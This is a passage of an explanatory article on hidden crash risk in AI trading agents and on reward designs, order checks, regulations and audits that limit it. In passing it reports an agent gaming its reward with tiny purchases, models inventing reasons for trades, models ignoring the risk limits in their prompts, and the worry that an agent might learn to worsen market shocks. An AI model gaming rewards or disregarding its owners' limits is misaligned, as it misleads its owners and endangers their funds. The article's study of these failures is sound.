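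Wang tested for skill by subtracting from each agent's return the part explained by its exposure to the market and to common styles of share, such as fast-growing or small companies. The remainder is called alpha. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. This alone would be weak evidence that the agents lacked skill, because the typical run was too short to detect anything but a very large alpha. But the agents' individual trades also did only about as well as the same trades with each share replaced by a random one from the same industry. Shares the agents sold went on to beat the S&P 500 by 0.32% over the next five days.

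The agents' caution also came at the wrong time. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February and 14% at its low in March. By the end of June, after much of the recovery, they were back to only 42%. An agent that sells after a crash suffers much of the fall and misses much of the recovery, though it does not hide risk the way a put seller does.

Wang's main experiment could not have revealed much hidden risk, because the agents could only buy shares and could not borrow or sell options. The study also has a single author and used mostly small and mid-size models. All the models' training data could have included information about 2020 and 2022, so Wang hid the names and dates in some runs to reduce this problem.

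A determined user can probably override an agent's default caution, because agents follow instructions about risk closely. In Wang's tests, a rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets reduced one model's share in stocks by 30 percentage points. Users of Barton and colleagues' platform could raise leverage just as easily. A user disappointed by a cautious agent can keep rewriting the prompt until the agent earns more, and may select a riskier agent without intending to.

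### Could an agent learn to profit from instability?

Regulators worry about instability in the wider market as well as the owner's losses. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the Deep?*, that a trading agent trained to maximise profit might learn to gain from instability, which could give it a reason to make a shock worse. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, was still raising this concern in June 2026.

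Suppose an agent owns 50,000 shares priced at $96, along with puts on 100,000 shares that have a strike price of $95 and expire that afternoon. It sells its shares quickly, at an average price of $94.50, which pushes the market price down to $93. It has lost $75,000 on the shares, but the puts are now worth $200,000. A person who did this on purpose could be prosecuted for market manipulation, but a program could learn to do it simply because selling quickly while holding puts led to a higher reward.

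Evidence supports some parts of this concern. The simulated traders from 2023 made bubbles larger when they had no experience of a crash. On the first of Barton and colleagues' platforms, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. Agents can therefore add to instability without aiming to, especially when they share a model and see similar information. The crowding was not a sign that the agents had discovered a profitable trade, since only 16% of the accounts finished with a profit.

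None of the experiments described here has shown an agent learning to create instability because it is profitable, and the idea is still conjecture. The agent's orders would have to move prices, and its training would have to let it experience the effect, which rules out training on past prices alone. It could learn in a simulation with other traders or through live trading, most easily in a small market where its orders are relatively large. It would also have to experience profitable instability often enough to learn from it, and real crises are rare.

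## Building risk into the objective and the order flow

Most of the agents in these experiments had few restraints beyond their instructions and, in some cases, a risk check. Owners can also penalize risk in the agent's reward, which changes what it tries to do, and have separate software check its orders, which limits the harm if it tries the wrong thing. Each method reduces profit somewhat or takes some effort, and most correct omission but not under-sampling.

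### Penalties for risk

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from each day's profit. In the mean-variance version, which goes back to Harry Markowitz's work on portfolios in 1952, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the return:

reward = r − (k/2) × r²

Here r is the day's return and k represents how much the owner dislikes risk. Squaring makes one large loss count for more than many small ones with the same total. It also penalises a large gain as heavily as an equal loss, which few owners want.

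In the running example, the account earns 0.05% on an average ordinary day and loses 60% on one day in 1,000. With k = 3 and the true odds of a crash, the penalty lowers the average reward from −0.01% to about −0.065%. In a year without a crash, it lowers the average only from 0.05% to 0.0494%. To make selling crash insurance unattractive in that year, k would have to be above 235, and the agent would then refuse to hold an ordinary share index. The penalty therefore corrects the reward's omission of risk only when the risk appears in the data.

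A composite reward combines several measures. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, use four:

R = w₁ × annualised return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio

Downside deviation is the square root of the average squared loss, with profitable days counted as zero. The other two new terms depend on beta, which is how much the portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Differential return is the average amount by which the agent beats a benchmark, divided by beta. The Treynor ratio is the annual return above the risk-free rate, also divided by beta.

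Srivastava and colleagues trained agents on past share prices with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. On Nvidia shares, their agent's largest fall from a peak was 8%, compared with up to 15% for strategies from a commercial trading platform. The agent's peak profit was also higher than the platform's, at 42% against 38% on Nvidia and 22% against 20% on Costco. These results suggest that reducing risk did not reduce profit, but the comparison does not include the same agent trained on profit alone, so it doesn't show how much the reward contributed. Most of the tests also cover a single share and have no error bars.

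Choosing the weights is the hard part. In a calm year, the account in the running example has an annualised return of 12.5% and a daily downside deviation of about 0.12%. With equal weights, the return term would be about 100 times larger than the penalty. Srivastava and colleagues suggest rescaling the terms to similar sizes, but a developer who does this with data from a calm period will still underrate the risk of a crash.

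The terms that divide by beta can even favour hidden risk. Suppose the account's calm-year returns move by only 0.3% for each 1% move in the market, a beta of 0.3. With a safe rate of zero, its Treynor ratio is 12.5% / 0.3, or 0.42. The earlier index fund, with a return of 7.5% and a beta of 1, has a ratio of 0.075. Selling crash insurance scores more than five times as high as holding the index.

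Srivastava and colleagues choose the weights by training an agent with each of many combinations that add up to 1 and comparing the results on historical data. With four weights in steps of 0.1, this takes 286 training runs. If the historical data contain no crash, a developer who picks the agent with the best return will probably pick one trained with a small penalty for risk.

### When the reward has a floor

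Developers often limit how high or low a reward can go, because extreme values make training unstable. Li (2026), in *Towards Smarter Trading*, a master's thesis, trained small language models to trade five American shares with a five-part reward. The largest part, with 60% of the weight, depends on how much the trade adds to the account over five days compared with doing nothing:

score = tanh(added return / 0.02)

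The tanh function flattens out at 1 and −1. A 2% gain scores 0.76 and a 5% gain 0.99, so one lucky week cannot dominate training. But a 5% loss scores −0.99 and a 60% loss −1.00, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer the smaller loss.

For the running example, this floor makes a losing trade look good even with the true odds. Five ordinary days earn about 0.25%, which scores 0.12. A week with a crash scores −1, but comes only about once in 200 weeks. The average is:

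0.995 × 0.124 − 0.005 × 1 ≈ 0.12

An agent with this reward would sell crash insurance even if its training data contained crashes at the correct rate. Li's agents could only buy and sell shares, so they had less opportunity to exploit the floor.

In early runs, the agent did exploit another part of the reward by learning to buy tiny amounts, which broke no trading rule and so earned a small positive score. Li added a penalty for purchases worth less than 2% of the account and gave purchases of 5% to 15% the highest score for sizing.

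The thesis also measures the downside of letting the agent control its position size. Li trained one version that chose how much to buy and another that was always either fully invested or not invested at all, then tested both over 101 trading days to the end of March 2026.

| | Average return | Average largest fall | Valid decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that chooses its size | 1.96% | 9.23% | 31.4% |
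| All-or-nothing agent | 3.17% | 12.19% | 73.3% |
| Buying and holding the five shares | 3.14% | 13.09% | – |

When the agent chose the size of its trades, its return was 1.2 percentage points lower and its largest fall was 3 points smaller. However, the simulator rejected more than two thirds of its decisions and treated each as a choice to do nothing. The smaller fall may therefore be partly due to rejected orders rather than good judgement about size.

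### Training on the worst outcomes

An owner who cares mainly about large losses can train the agent to reduce expected shortfall. Calculating it directly means first finding the cut-off for the worst outcomes, which changes whenever the agent's behaviour changes. In 2000 the mathematicians Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that avoids this problem:

ES_α = the lowest value, over all choices of a, of a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / (1 − α)

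L is the loss, α is the confidence level and a is a guess at the cut-off. The formula takes the average amount by which losses exceed the guess, scales it up because such losses are rare, and adds the guess. The total is too large if the guess is too low, because too many losses exceed it, or too high, because the guess itself adds too much. In the running example, with α = 97.5% and the true odds, a guess of zero gives 4.7% and a guess of 1% gives 3.4%. A guess of 0.35%, which is the value at risk, gives the smallest total, the expected shortfall of 2.8% found earlier.

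A program can improve the guess, *a*, and the policy together. After each simulated day, it raises *a* by 39 small steps if the loss was larger than *a*, and otherwise lowers it by one step. The guess settles where one loss in 40, or 2.5%, exceeds it. The program also changes its policy to reduce the losses beyond *a*. Developers can subtract expected shortfall from the reward or cap the shortfall. *A Martingale approach to continuous Portfolio Optimization under CVaR like constraints* (2025) caps expected shortfall using the same formula, but measures it relative to the portfolio's average result.

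Learning this way is slow because the agent learns to reduce its worst losses only from the days beyond the cut-off. A thousand simulated days contain about 25 of these, so the agent needs about 40 simulated days for each useful example. The crash also makes the estimate of expected shortfall more erratic. About 37% of thousand-day samples contain no crash, and their estimate is about 0.4%. With one crash it is 2.8%, and with two it is 5.2%. An agent that updates its policy after each sample would keep switching between ignoring crashes and overreacting to them.

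An agent planning over many days can add up its expected profit day by day, but the expected shortfall for a year is not the sum of the daily figures. Programmers have used shortcuts to split the yearly problem into daily ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites 2023 work showing that popular versions of these shortcuts can miss the best policy, however finely the programmer divides the calculation.

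Expected shortfall corrects omission because it gives large losses more weight. It can also correct truncation if the developer measures the loss over the whole life of each trade. But it makes the agent depend more on rare losses, so under-sampling them does more damage. Simulating extra crashes, and using importance sampling to correct for the extra ones, can speed up learning.

### Setting a limit and letting training find the price

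Most owners would find it easier to name a limit than to choose a penalty weight. A constrained Markov decision process is a version of reinforcement learning in which the owner sets the limit and training finds the weight. In addition to the reward, each action has a cost, such as the loss it would cause in a crash. With one limit, d, the problem is:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected reward under a policy π, and J_c(π) is the expected cost. The usual solution combines them into a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

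J_r(π) − λ × [J_c(π) − d]

The multiplier, λ, is the price the agent pays for each unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost.
2. Measure its expected cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never let it fall below zero: new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (cost − d)), where η sets the size of the change.

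Suppose the agent divides an account of $500,000 between a safe strategy and selling options. The safe strategy earns 0.02% a day and loses nothing under stress. Selling options appears to earn 0.05% a day but loses 60% under stress. The owner limits the stress loss to 10% of the account. If the agent puts a share x of the account into options, then:

Daily profit = 0.02% + 0.03% × x

Stress loss = 60% × x

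The agent reaches the limit when the share of its money in options is x = 10% / 60%, or one sixth. It then appears to earn 0.025% a day, or $125, compared with $250 if it put everything into options and $100 if it stayed safe. A crash would cost it $50,000, compared with $300,000 if it had put everything into options.

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of stress loss at which adding options no longer improves the objective. Moving the whole account into options would add 0.0003 to the daily return and 0.6 to the stress loss, so λ = 0.0003 / 0.6 = 0.0005. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the multiplier as a shadow price, the amount the owner would gain by relaxing the limit slightly. Here, raising the limit from 10% to 11% would add $2.50 a day to apparent profit and $5,000 to the loss in a crash.

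That exchange is worthwhile only if crashes happen less than once every 2,000 days. If they happen once every 1,000 days, as in the running example, the owner would earn more on average with no options. The limit keeps the loss acceptable, but the agent still overestimates the profit.

Training reaches the multiplier by trial and error. Suppose λ starts at zero and η is 0.0004.

| Round | λ | Agent's choice | Stress loss | Change in λ |
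|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All options | 60% | +0.00020 |
| 2 | 0.00020 | All options | 60% | +0.00020 |
| 3 | 0.00040 | All options | 60% | +0.00020 |
| 4 | 0.00060 | All safe | 0% | −0.00004 |
| 5 | 0.00056 | All safe | 0% | −0.00004 |
| 6 | 0.00052 | All safe | 0% | −0.00004 |
| 7 | 0.00048 | All options | 60% | +0.00020 |

From round 7, the agent repeats a cycle of one round in options and five in the safe strategy. On average it has one sixth of the account in options, but it never chooses that split in any round. At a multiplier of exactly 0.0005, every split gets the same score, so even the right multiplier does not determine how much the agent should hold in options.

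This happens because profit and stress loss both rise linearly. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) proves that, in its setting, the right multiplier leads to a single best policy if the problem is strictly convex. Strict convexity roughly means that each further step towards risk is less attractive than the last. A penalty on the squared return would have this effect here.

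In larger problems the agent cannot work out the best choice in each round, so it improves its policy gradually. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls PPO-Lagrangian the dominant method in practice. This method scores each action by how much more reward than usual it brings, minus λ times the extra cost. The survey also reports a proof that the best result with a multiplier equals the best result under the limit itself. During training, though, the agent may exceed the limit many times, as it does in the first three rounds here, so it should not learn with real money.

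### A limit that never binds

The method fails if the developer estimates the cost from data without a crash. Suppose the developer measures the stress loss as the worst day in the record. In a calm year, the worst day for an account fully in options would be a loss of about 0.5%. That is far below 10%, so the third step leaves λ at zero. The agent then faces no penalty for risk and puts everything into options. If it could borrow, it could build a position nearly 20 times the size of the account before the measured loss reached 10%. A crash would then cost about 12 times the owner's money.

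Better data would not help if the developer defined the cost as the average loss from crashes. If an account in options loses 60% in a crash, and the true chance of a crash is 0.001 a day, the average loss is only 0.06% a day. A 10% limit on that average would never restrict the agent either. The cost has to be the loss if a crash happens, calculated from a specified fall in prices. The developer then doesn't need to know how often crashes happen, so the limit gives some protection against under-sampling them.

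A limit on expected cost also permits large risks on some days. The agent could put everything into options on a randomly chosen one in six days and stay safe on the others. Its average stress loss would be exactly 10%, and its average profit would be the same as if it kept one-sixth of the account in options every day. But a crash on one of the chosen days would take 60% of the account.

Averages work for costs that build up gradually, such as trading fees. For a loss that could ruin the account, the owner needs a limit that holds every day. Software can enforce this limit by reducing the agent's proposed share of options to one sixth before placing any order.

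A daily limit can cost more than an average limit. Suppose options pay 0.08% on one day in six and 0.05% on the rest, and the agent can tell which is which. Under the average limit, it can take all its risk on the better days and earn 0.03% a day overall, while under the daily limit it earns about 0.026%. The owner gives up about $21 a day to avoid having the whole account at risk on the better days.

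### Checking the reasoning as well as the profit

Developers can also reward a language model for the quality of the reasoning behind a trade. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a model from learning to buy recent winners and invent reasons afterwards. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to choose Chinese shares from daily news. Its market reward, r, was the return over the next ten days relative to the index, after trading costs.

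A second language model judged the reasoning. It gave three scores: whether the evidence in the news supported the reasoning, whether the choice of shares followed from the reasoning, and whether the choice matched the evidence. The average, s, ran from 0 to 1. In one version of the training, the reward was r + 2s. In the other version it was:

r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

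With perfect reasoning, a 4% gain counts as 6% and a 4% loss as 4%. With worthless reasoning, the gain counts as 2% and the loss as 8%. The agent therefore does better with sound reasoning whether it makes or loses money.

A simpler formula, r × s, let the model reduce the penalty for a losing trade by reasoning poorly, because a low reasoning score brings the reward closer to zero. When Sun and colleagues tested this formula, the average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable choices and 0.578 on losing ones. With their two-part formula, the score on losing choices was 0.966.

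The main test ran from July to October 2025. The model had trained only on Chinese data, so testing it on American shares would show whether it had learned anything more general.

| Training | Return, China | Largest fall, China | Invented claims, China | Return, US | Largest fall, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 9.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% | 5.1% |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
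| Added reasoning score (r + 2s) | 39.4% | 12.0% | 0.4% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Two-part formula | 37.8% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |

Training on profit alone made the model invent far more of its reasons. Checking the reasoning almost eliminated invented reasons in China, but it did not make the portfolio safer. Both versions with a reasoning check had deeper falls there than the version trained on profit alone, by more than the variation between training runs. In America the untrained model earned the most, although its lead over the two-part formula was small compared with the variation between runs.

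None of the three scores measures how much a trade could lose. An accurate, logical argument for selling puts would pass all of them even if it omitted that risk. The check reduces what the agent learns from lucky profits, but it cannot teach the agent about a crash that is missing from the data. The test covers four months in which both markets rose, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge not testing the method over a full market cycle. They also leave open whether longer training would teach the model to fool the judge.

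Checking also takes time. The news for each decision ran to about 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Sun and colleagues first picked out the passages about the chosen shares, which cut the judge's reading to about 10,000 tokens and halved the time per evaluation.

### Checks outside the agent

Unlike all these methods, an outside check does not rely on the agent having learned the right behavior. The agent proposes an order, separate software works out what the account would look like afterwards, and the order reaches the market only if the result is within the limits. The agent should not be able to change the limits or place orders any other way.

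Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built such a system for prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens. A language model estimates the probability of each event, and ordinary code decides what to buy. The code applies five hard constraints:

- a cap on each trade
- a cap on all open positions together
- a cap on contracts that depend on the same event
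- a stop-loss that closes a position when it has lost a set fraction of its cost
- a halt on new positions when the account has fallen too far from its peak

The code also stakes only a quarter of the Kelly amount, because the model's probabilities may be wrong. In one case the model put the chance that crude oil would not reach $100 by the end of March at 82%, while the market price implied 34.6%. The full Kelly stake would have been 72.5% of the account, but the code proposed 18.1%.

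Wang and colleagues reran past decisions from a live account under different trading rules, with the same forecasts each time.

| Trading rule | Trades | Profit as a share of money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Buy whenever the forecast looks favourable, $10 each | 58 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, with larger stakes where the forecast looks better | 58 | −55.5% |
| Buy only when the apparent advantage exceeds 5 points, $10 each | 48 | −9.3% |
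| Apply the full system's checks, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% |
| Apply the checks and quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

The checks reduced losses by removing some of the worst forecasts, so safety and profit improved together. Most of the later gain came from the size of the stakes. Plausible results for the full system range from 3.8% to 30%, but that calculation treats the trades as independent, and several may have depended on the same news. The comparison held every position until the event was settled or the study ended, so it did not test the stop-loss. It also doesn't report the largest fall under each rule, so it can't show how well the five constraints protected against losses.

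Writing the same limits into the agent's prompt is easier but unreliable. Wang and colleagues cite *Prediction Arena*, an experiment in which six language models each traded $10,000 for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%. The models often ignored the risk advice in their prompts, and the only controls that worked were written in code, including a cap of 15% of the account in any one market.

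A model may also break a limit by mistake. One of the models Li trained often tried to spend more cash than it had, although the prompt stated the amount, which Li attributes to weak arithmetic. Barton and colleagues' agents did follow their users' leverage figures closely, so a prompt can change what an agent usually does. But a risk limit also has to hold on unusual days, when the model misreads a number or produces a persuasive argument for an exception.

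Even a stop-loss written in code sets only the price at which selling begins, not the price the owner receives. In one of Li's simulated tests, the agent held JPMorgan shares with a stop at $300. It made decisions once a day, and by the time it sold, the price was $293.55. Checking the price every second would have helped if it had fallen gradually, but not if it had dropped suddenly overnight. Stop-losses also sell some positions just before they recover, and those missed gains are part of the cost of protection.

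### The checks that regulators require

The law requires brokers and trading firms to run some order checks. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar platform, including those that give customers such access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, requires these brokers to maintain controls that systematically limit their financial exposure. The controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* adds that brokers test these controls periodically and that the chief executive certifies them every year.

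The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages they send to the market, and how often a strategy can repeat automatically. Supervisors have applied the rules differently, so the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance in February 2026 to make supervision more consistent. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that firms must have hard blocks, which stop an order automatically. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn a trader before the order goes out.

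RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. It does not undo completed trades. If the owner of the put-selling account used one at noon, the agent could sell no more puts, but those it sold in the morning would still be open. Closing them means buying puts back, possibly in a falling market, so the owner also needs a plan for reducing positions.

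These rules mainly target faulty orders. The ESMA guidance draws on a review that followed a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* describes the order checks as a way to prevent erroneous orders and system failures that could disrupt markets. A put sale of normal size at a normal price would pass these checks because it is not an error.

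A rule does not guarantee that a firm's controls work, either. The American rule was already in force when Knight Capital's server sent millions of unwanted orders in 2012, and the SEC later penalised Knight for breaking it.

### How an approved order can still lead to a breach

A check on each order runs only when the agent places one. The put seller's morning sale took its leverage to only 1.9, so the software would have approved it. The afternoon's fall in the share price then pushed leverage over the limit of 2, but there was no new order for the software to block.

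RTS 6 allows for this problem by requiring more than one kind of control. In its introduction, the European Commission says firms should check orders before they reach the market and use separate controls after trading to monitor market and credit risk. But if a control reacts after prices have moved, the firm may not find a buyer for the position at a reasonable price.

To prevent a contingent breach, the software has to test the whole account under a severe price move before it approves an order. Suppose the owner wants leverage to stay at or below 2 even if the share falls to $85. If the agent sells puts on N shares, it would lose $10 on each, less the premium of 2 cents, and would have to hold N shares worth $85 each. The condition is:

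85N ≤ 2 × (500,000 − 9.98N)

This gives a maximum of 9,527 shares, compared with 10,526 under a check on today's leverage alone. The stricter check costs the agent about $20 a day in premiums but stops it from selling puts that would take it over the limit in that fall. The agent could still exceed the limit in a deeper fall, so the protection depends on how well the owner chooses the test.

The software must also run the test when prices change, not only when the agent tries to trade. If the share drifts down to $97, a further fall to $82 becomes more plausible, and the position that passed at the open may no longer pass. The software needs data on everything the owner holds, because an agent with accounts at two brokers could pass each broker's checks while the combined position fails.

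A badly designed check can make a breach last longer. Suppose leverage has risen to 2.12 and the agent wants to sell enough shares to bring it down to 2.05. Software that rejects every order leaving leverage above the limit of 2 would block the sale. Wang and colleagues' drawdown halt avoids this by stopping only new positions. Any hard limit needs a similar exception for orders that reduce risk. The software should judge the reduction by the stress loss of the whole account, because an agent could otherwise present a new bet as a hedge.

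## Auditing exposure over longer periods

Order checks can apply the owner's limits thousands of times a day. Every few months, someone should also review whether those limits still capture the account's real risk. An auditor can study the agent's returns, which show what it has earned, or its positions, which show what it could lose. Returns are easier to get, and outside investors may have nothing else. When Foster and Young wrote about hedge funds in 2008, the funds only had to give investors regular audited statements of gains and losses.

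### How long a calm record must be

Suppose an agent has traded for n days without a crash, and its owner wants to rule out the risk in the running example, a 60% loss on one day in 1,000. If the daily probability of a crash is 0.001, the chance of n calm days in a row is 0.999ⁿ. To reject that probability with 95% confidence, the owner needs a record that would occur at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

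That is about 3,000 trading days, or 12 years. Dividing 3 by the daily crash probability gives the approximate number of trading days needed, so ruling out a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take about 120 years.

Even 12 years without a crash would not show that the strategy makes money. With a gain of 0.05% on ordinary days and a loss of 60% in a crash, the agent breaks even if it crashes about once every 1,200 days. Ruling out more frequent crashes takes more than 14 years. A much safer agent could also fail the test by bad luck. With a crash probability of 1 in 10,000 a day, it has a 26% chance of crashing within the 12 years.

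Running twelve copies of the agent for one year is no substitute for a longer audit if they all sell insurance against the same market crash, because none of them will show the losses from a crash in a calm year. A developer who replaces the model every few months also has to restart the audit each time, unless the new version trades just like the old one.

### Counting bad days

Banks test their risk estimates over a much shorter period. If a bank's 99% value at risk (VaR) is accurate, losses should exceed it on about 1% of days, or 2.5 times in 250 days. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, is the usual reference for testing whether the number of these exceptions is too far from 1%. If there are x exceptions in 250 days, the test statistic is:

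LR = 2 × [x ln(x/250) + (250 − x) ln(1 − x/250) − x ln(0.01) − (250 − x) ln(0.99)]

The first two terms measure how well the record fits its own exception rate, and the last two measure how well it fits a rate of 1%. By the usual standard, the VaR model fails if LR is above 3.84. Six exceptions give an LR of 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so a model that understates risk fails once it has seven exceptions.

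Many bad models pass. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for different cut-offs:

| Exceptions needed to reject a model | Accurate models rejected | Models with twice the correct exception rate accepted | Models with three times the correct rate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

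No single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so the committee uses three zones. Up to four exceptions raise little concern, five to nine lead to questions and a higher capital requirement, and at ten or more the model is presumed wrong. In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1999) also found that Kupiec's test caught inaccurate models less than half the time in most of his simulated cases.

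For hidden crash risk, the test's low power is a smaller problem than its equal weighting of all exceptions. It counts a 60% loss as one exception, just like a 0.5% loss. In the running example, VaR estimated from a calm year is 0.42% of the account, and losses exceed it on about 1.1% of days, crashes included. The estimate is nearly right, so it should pass. Lopez's alternative adds the square of the excess loss to each exception's score. With losses measured in percentage points, a crash would score about 3,550 and most ordinary exceptions close to 1, but a year without a crash would still look normal.

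In a calm year, the put seller has no exceptions, which gives an LR of 5.03. The model fails only because exceptions were rarer than expected, so an owner might conclude that the risk estimate was too cautious.

### Counting the failed attempts

A good record may also be the best of many that nobody mentions. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate the Sharpe ratio that a developer should expect from the best of N worthless strategies after testing them on y years of past prices:

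expected best ratio ≈ [0.42 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × Z(1 − 1/(eN))] / √y

Z(u) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share u of outcomes below it, and e is about 2.718. With ten strategies and one year of data, the best ratio is 1.57 on average, even though every true ratio is zero. With five years of data, 45 independent attempts are enough to produce a ratio of 1.

An owner can use this figure as the score to beat. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, adjust for returns that don't follow a bell curve as well as for the number of attempts. Both corrections need an honest count of attempts, which Bailey and colleagues complain that financial analysts rarely report. For an AI agent, the count should include every prompt, setting and random seed that the developer tried and dropped. The count is still needed when some data is kept aside for a final test, because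 a developer who tries enough strategies will find one that passes that test too.

This correction accounts for luck in choosing among strategies, but not for a crash missing from the data. The running example's ratio in a calm year is nearly 4. A developer would need to try about 15,000 worthless strategies to expect a ratio that high by chance, so the agent would pass easily. Adjusting for the shape of the returns wouldn't help either, because without a crash they look like a bell curve.

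### A test that option selling cannot fool

*A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (Foster and Young, 2012) offers a test of a manager's skill that allows for losses that haven't happened yet. It relies on the fact that an unskilled manager has at most a 1/N chance of multiplying a fund's value relative to its benchmark by N. If an owner waits for twentyfold growth relative to the benchmark before accepting that the manager has skill, an unskilled manager has at most a 5% chance of passing.

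If the account's owner in the running example reinvested all profits, the account would need about 24 years without a crash to grow twentyfold. The chance of going that long without a crash is about 0.25%.

Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, compare a similar test with the standard t-test, which assumes that returns are independent and follow a bell curve. In a hypothetical example, a fund holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months by selling options, with about a 2% chance of ruin each time. The t-test indicates with near certainty that the manager has skill, giving a t-statistic of 17, where about 2 is usually enough. Their test gives a p-value of 0.14, which is not significant. In another scheme, the fund adds about 0.33% a month with some random noise, so its returns look ordinary. After 25 years without a collapse, their test still gives a p-value of 0.37.

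A skilled trader can pass this test, but only with a long record. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, had a p-value of 0.013 on its market-adjusted returns from 1976 to 2010. A more sensitive version of the test, which also uses what the returns would have been with borrowed money, lowered this to 0.00095. But if Berkshire was singled out as the best of 500 shares, correcting for the other 499 raises the lower p-value to 0.475. An owner deciding whether to keep a trading agent after its first year will learn little from such a test beyond how weak the evidence is.

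### Backtests that a model remembers

Developers can't wait decades to see how an agent performs, so they usually test it on past prices, including past crashes. If the agent is a language model, though, its training data may include accounts of those crashes. An agent that uses this information could sell its shares in February 2020, before the March crash, and the backtest would then make it look able to avoid crashes.

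Wang measured this kind of memory directly. He asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the actual ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

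A backtest can also give an agent future information if it matches news to prices by date alone, as many do. If a company publishes its results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes, the agent can trade on them at the 4 p.m. price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when he used publication times and traded at the next morning's opening price.

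Wang's look-ahead-free benchmark is designed to prevent both leaks. It releases each headline only after its publication minute and fills orders at the next opening price. It also runs each period with and without real names and dates, and separately reports results from after a model's training cut-off. To check the software, it replays the model's recorded answers in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If this changes what the agent was shown before that day, information from the future has leaked. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. It caught all of them when the chosen days were ones on which the agent traded, but missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when the days were fixed in advance.

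These leaks don't always improve an agent's results. Giving Wang's agents the evening headlines early did not measurably raise their returns, and their heavy losses in the 2020 crash suggest that they made little use of any memory of it. But the check on the software cannot detect what a model remembers, and hiding names only makes a famous crash harder to recognise. The safest data come from after the training cut-off, which for a new model may cover just a few months. In Wang's 2026 period, the S&P 500 never fell more than 8.9% from its peak. To test an agent in a crash, an owner will therefore probably need older data, which the model may remember.

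### An audit of positions, step by step

An audit of positions avoids much of this difficulty, because the terms of a put determine what its seller would lose at any share price. The auditor can calculate the seller's loss in a crash without having observed a crash or knowing how likely one is.

The audit has six steps:

1. List everything the agent holds, including open orders and the strike and expiry date of each option. Take the list from the broker, since an agent or manager could report false positions.
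2. Add borrowing and any linked accounts. *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* warns that a fund that has sold crash insurance with borrowed money may be unable to meet its lenders' demands for collateral after a disaster.
3. Revalue the whole portfolio under past crashes and invented ones.
4. Work out how long it would take to sell, and let prices keep moving during that time.
5. Run the agent in a simulation of the same crash and let it trade.
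6. Record every limit that breaks along the way, even if the account is back within its limits at the end.

For example, an owner might have $500,000 in two accounts. The main account holds $400,000 of that money, and the agent has used it to sell 30-day puts on 7,000 shares with a strike of $95. The share trades at $100 and each put is worth $1. In a linked account with another broker, the agent has added $80,000 of borrowed money to the owner's other $100,000 and bought 1,800 of the same shares. The owner limits leverage to 2, counting puts at their full strike value, and losses to 20% of the owner's money.

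After a fall, the puts become more expensive, partly because buyers will pay more for protection. The put prices below are assumptions, but an auditor would calculate them with an option-pricing model. The last column uses a fall of 34%, about the same as the S&P 500's in early 2020.

| | Today | Fall of 10% | Fall of 15% | Fall of 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $100 | $90 | $85 | $66 |
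| Price of one put | $1 | $7.50 | $12 | $29 |
| Loss on the puts | – | $45,500 | $77,000 | $196,000 |
| Loss on the shares | – | $18,000 | $27,000 | $61,200 |
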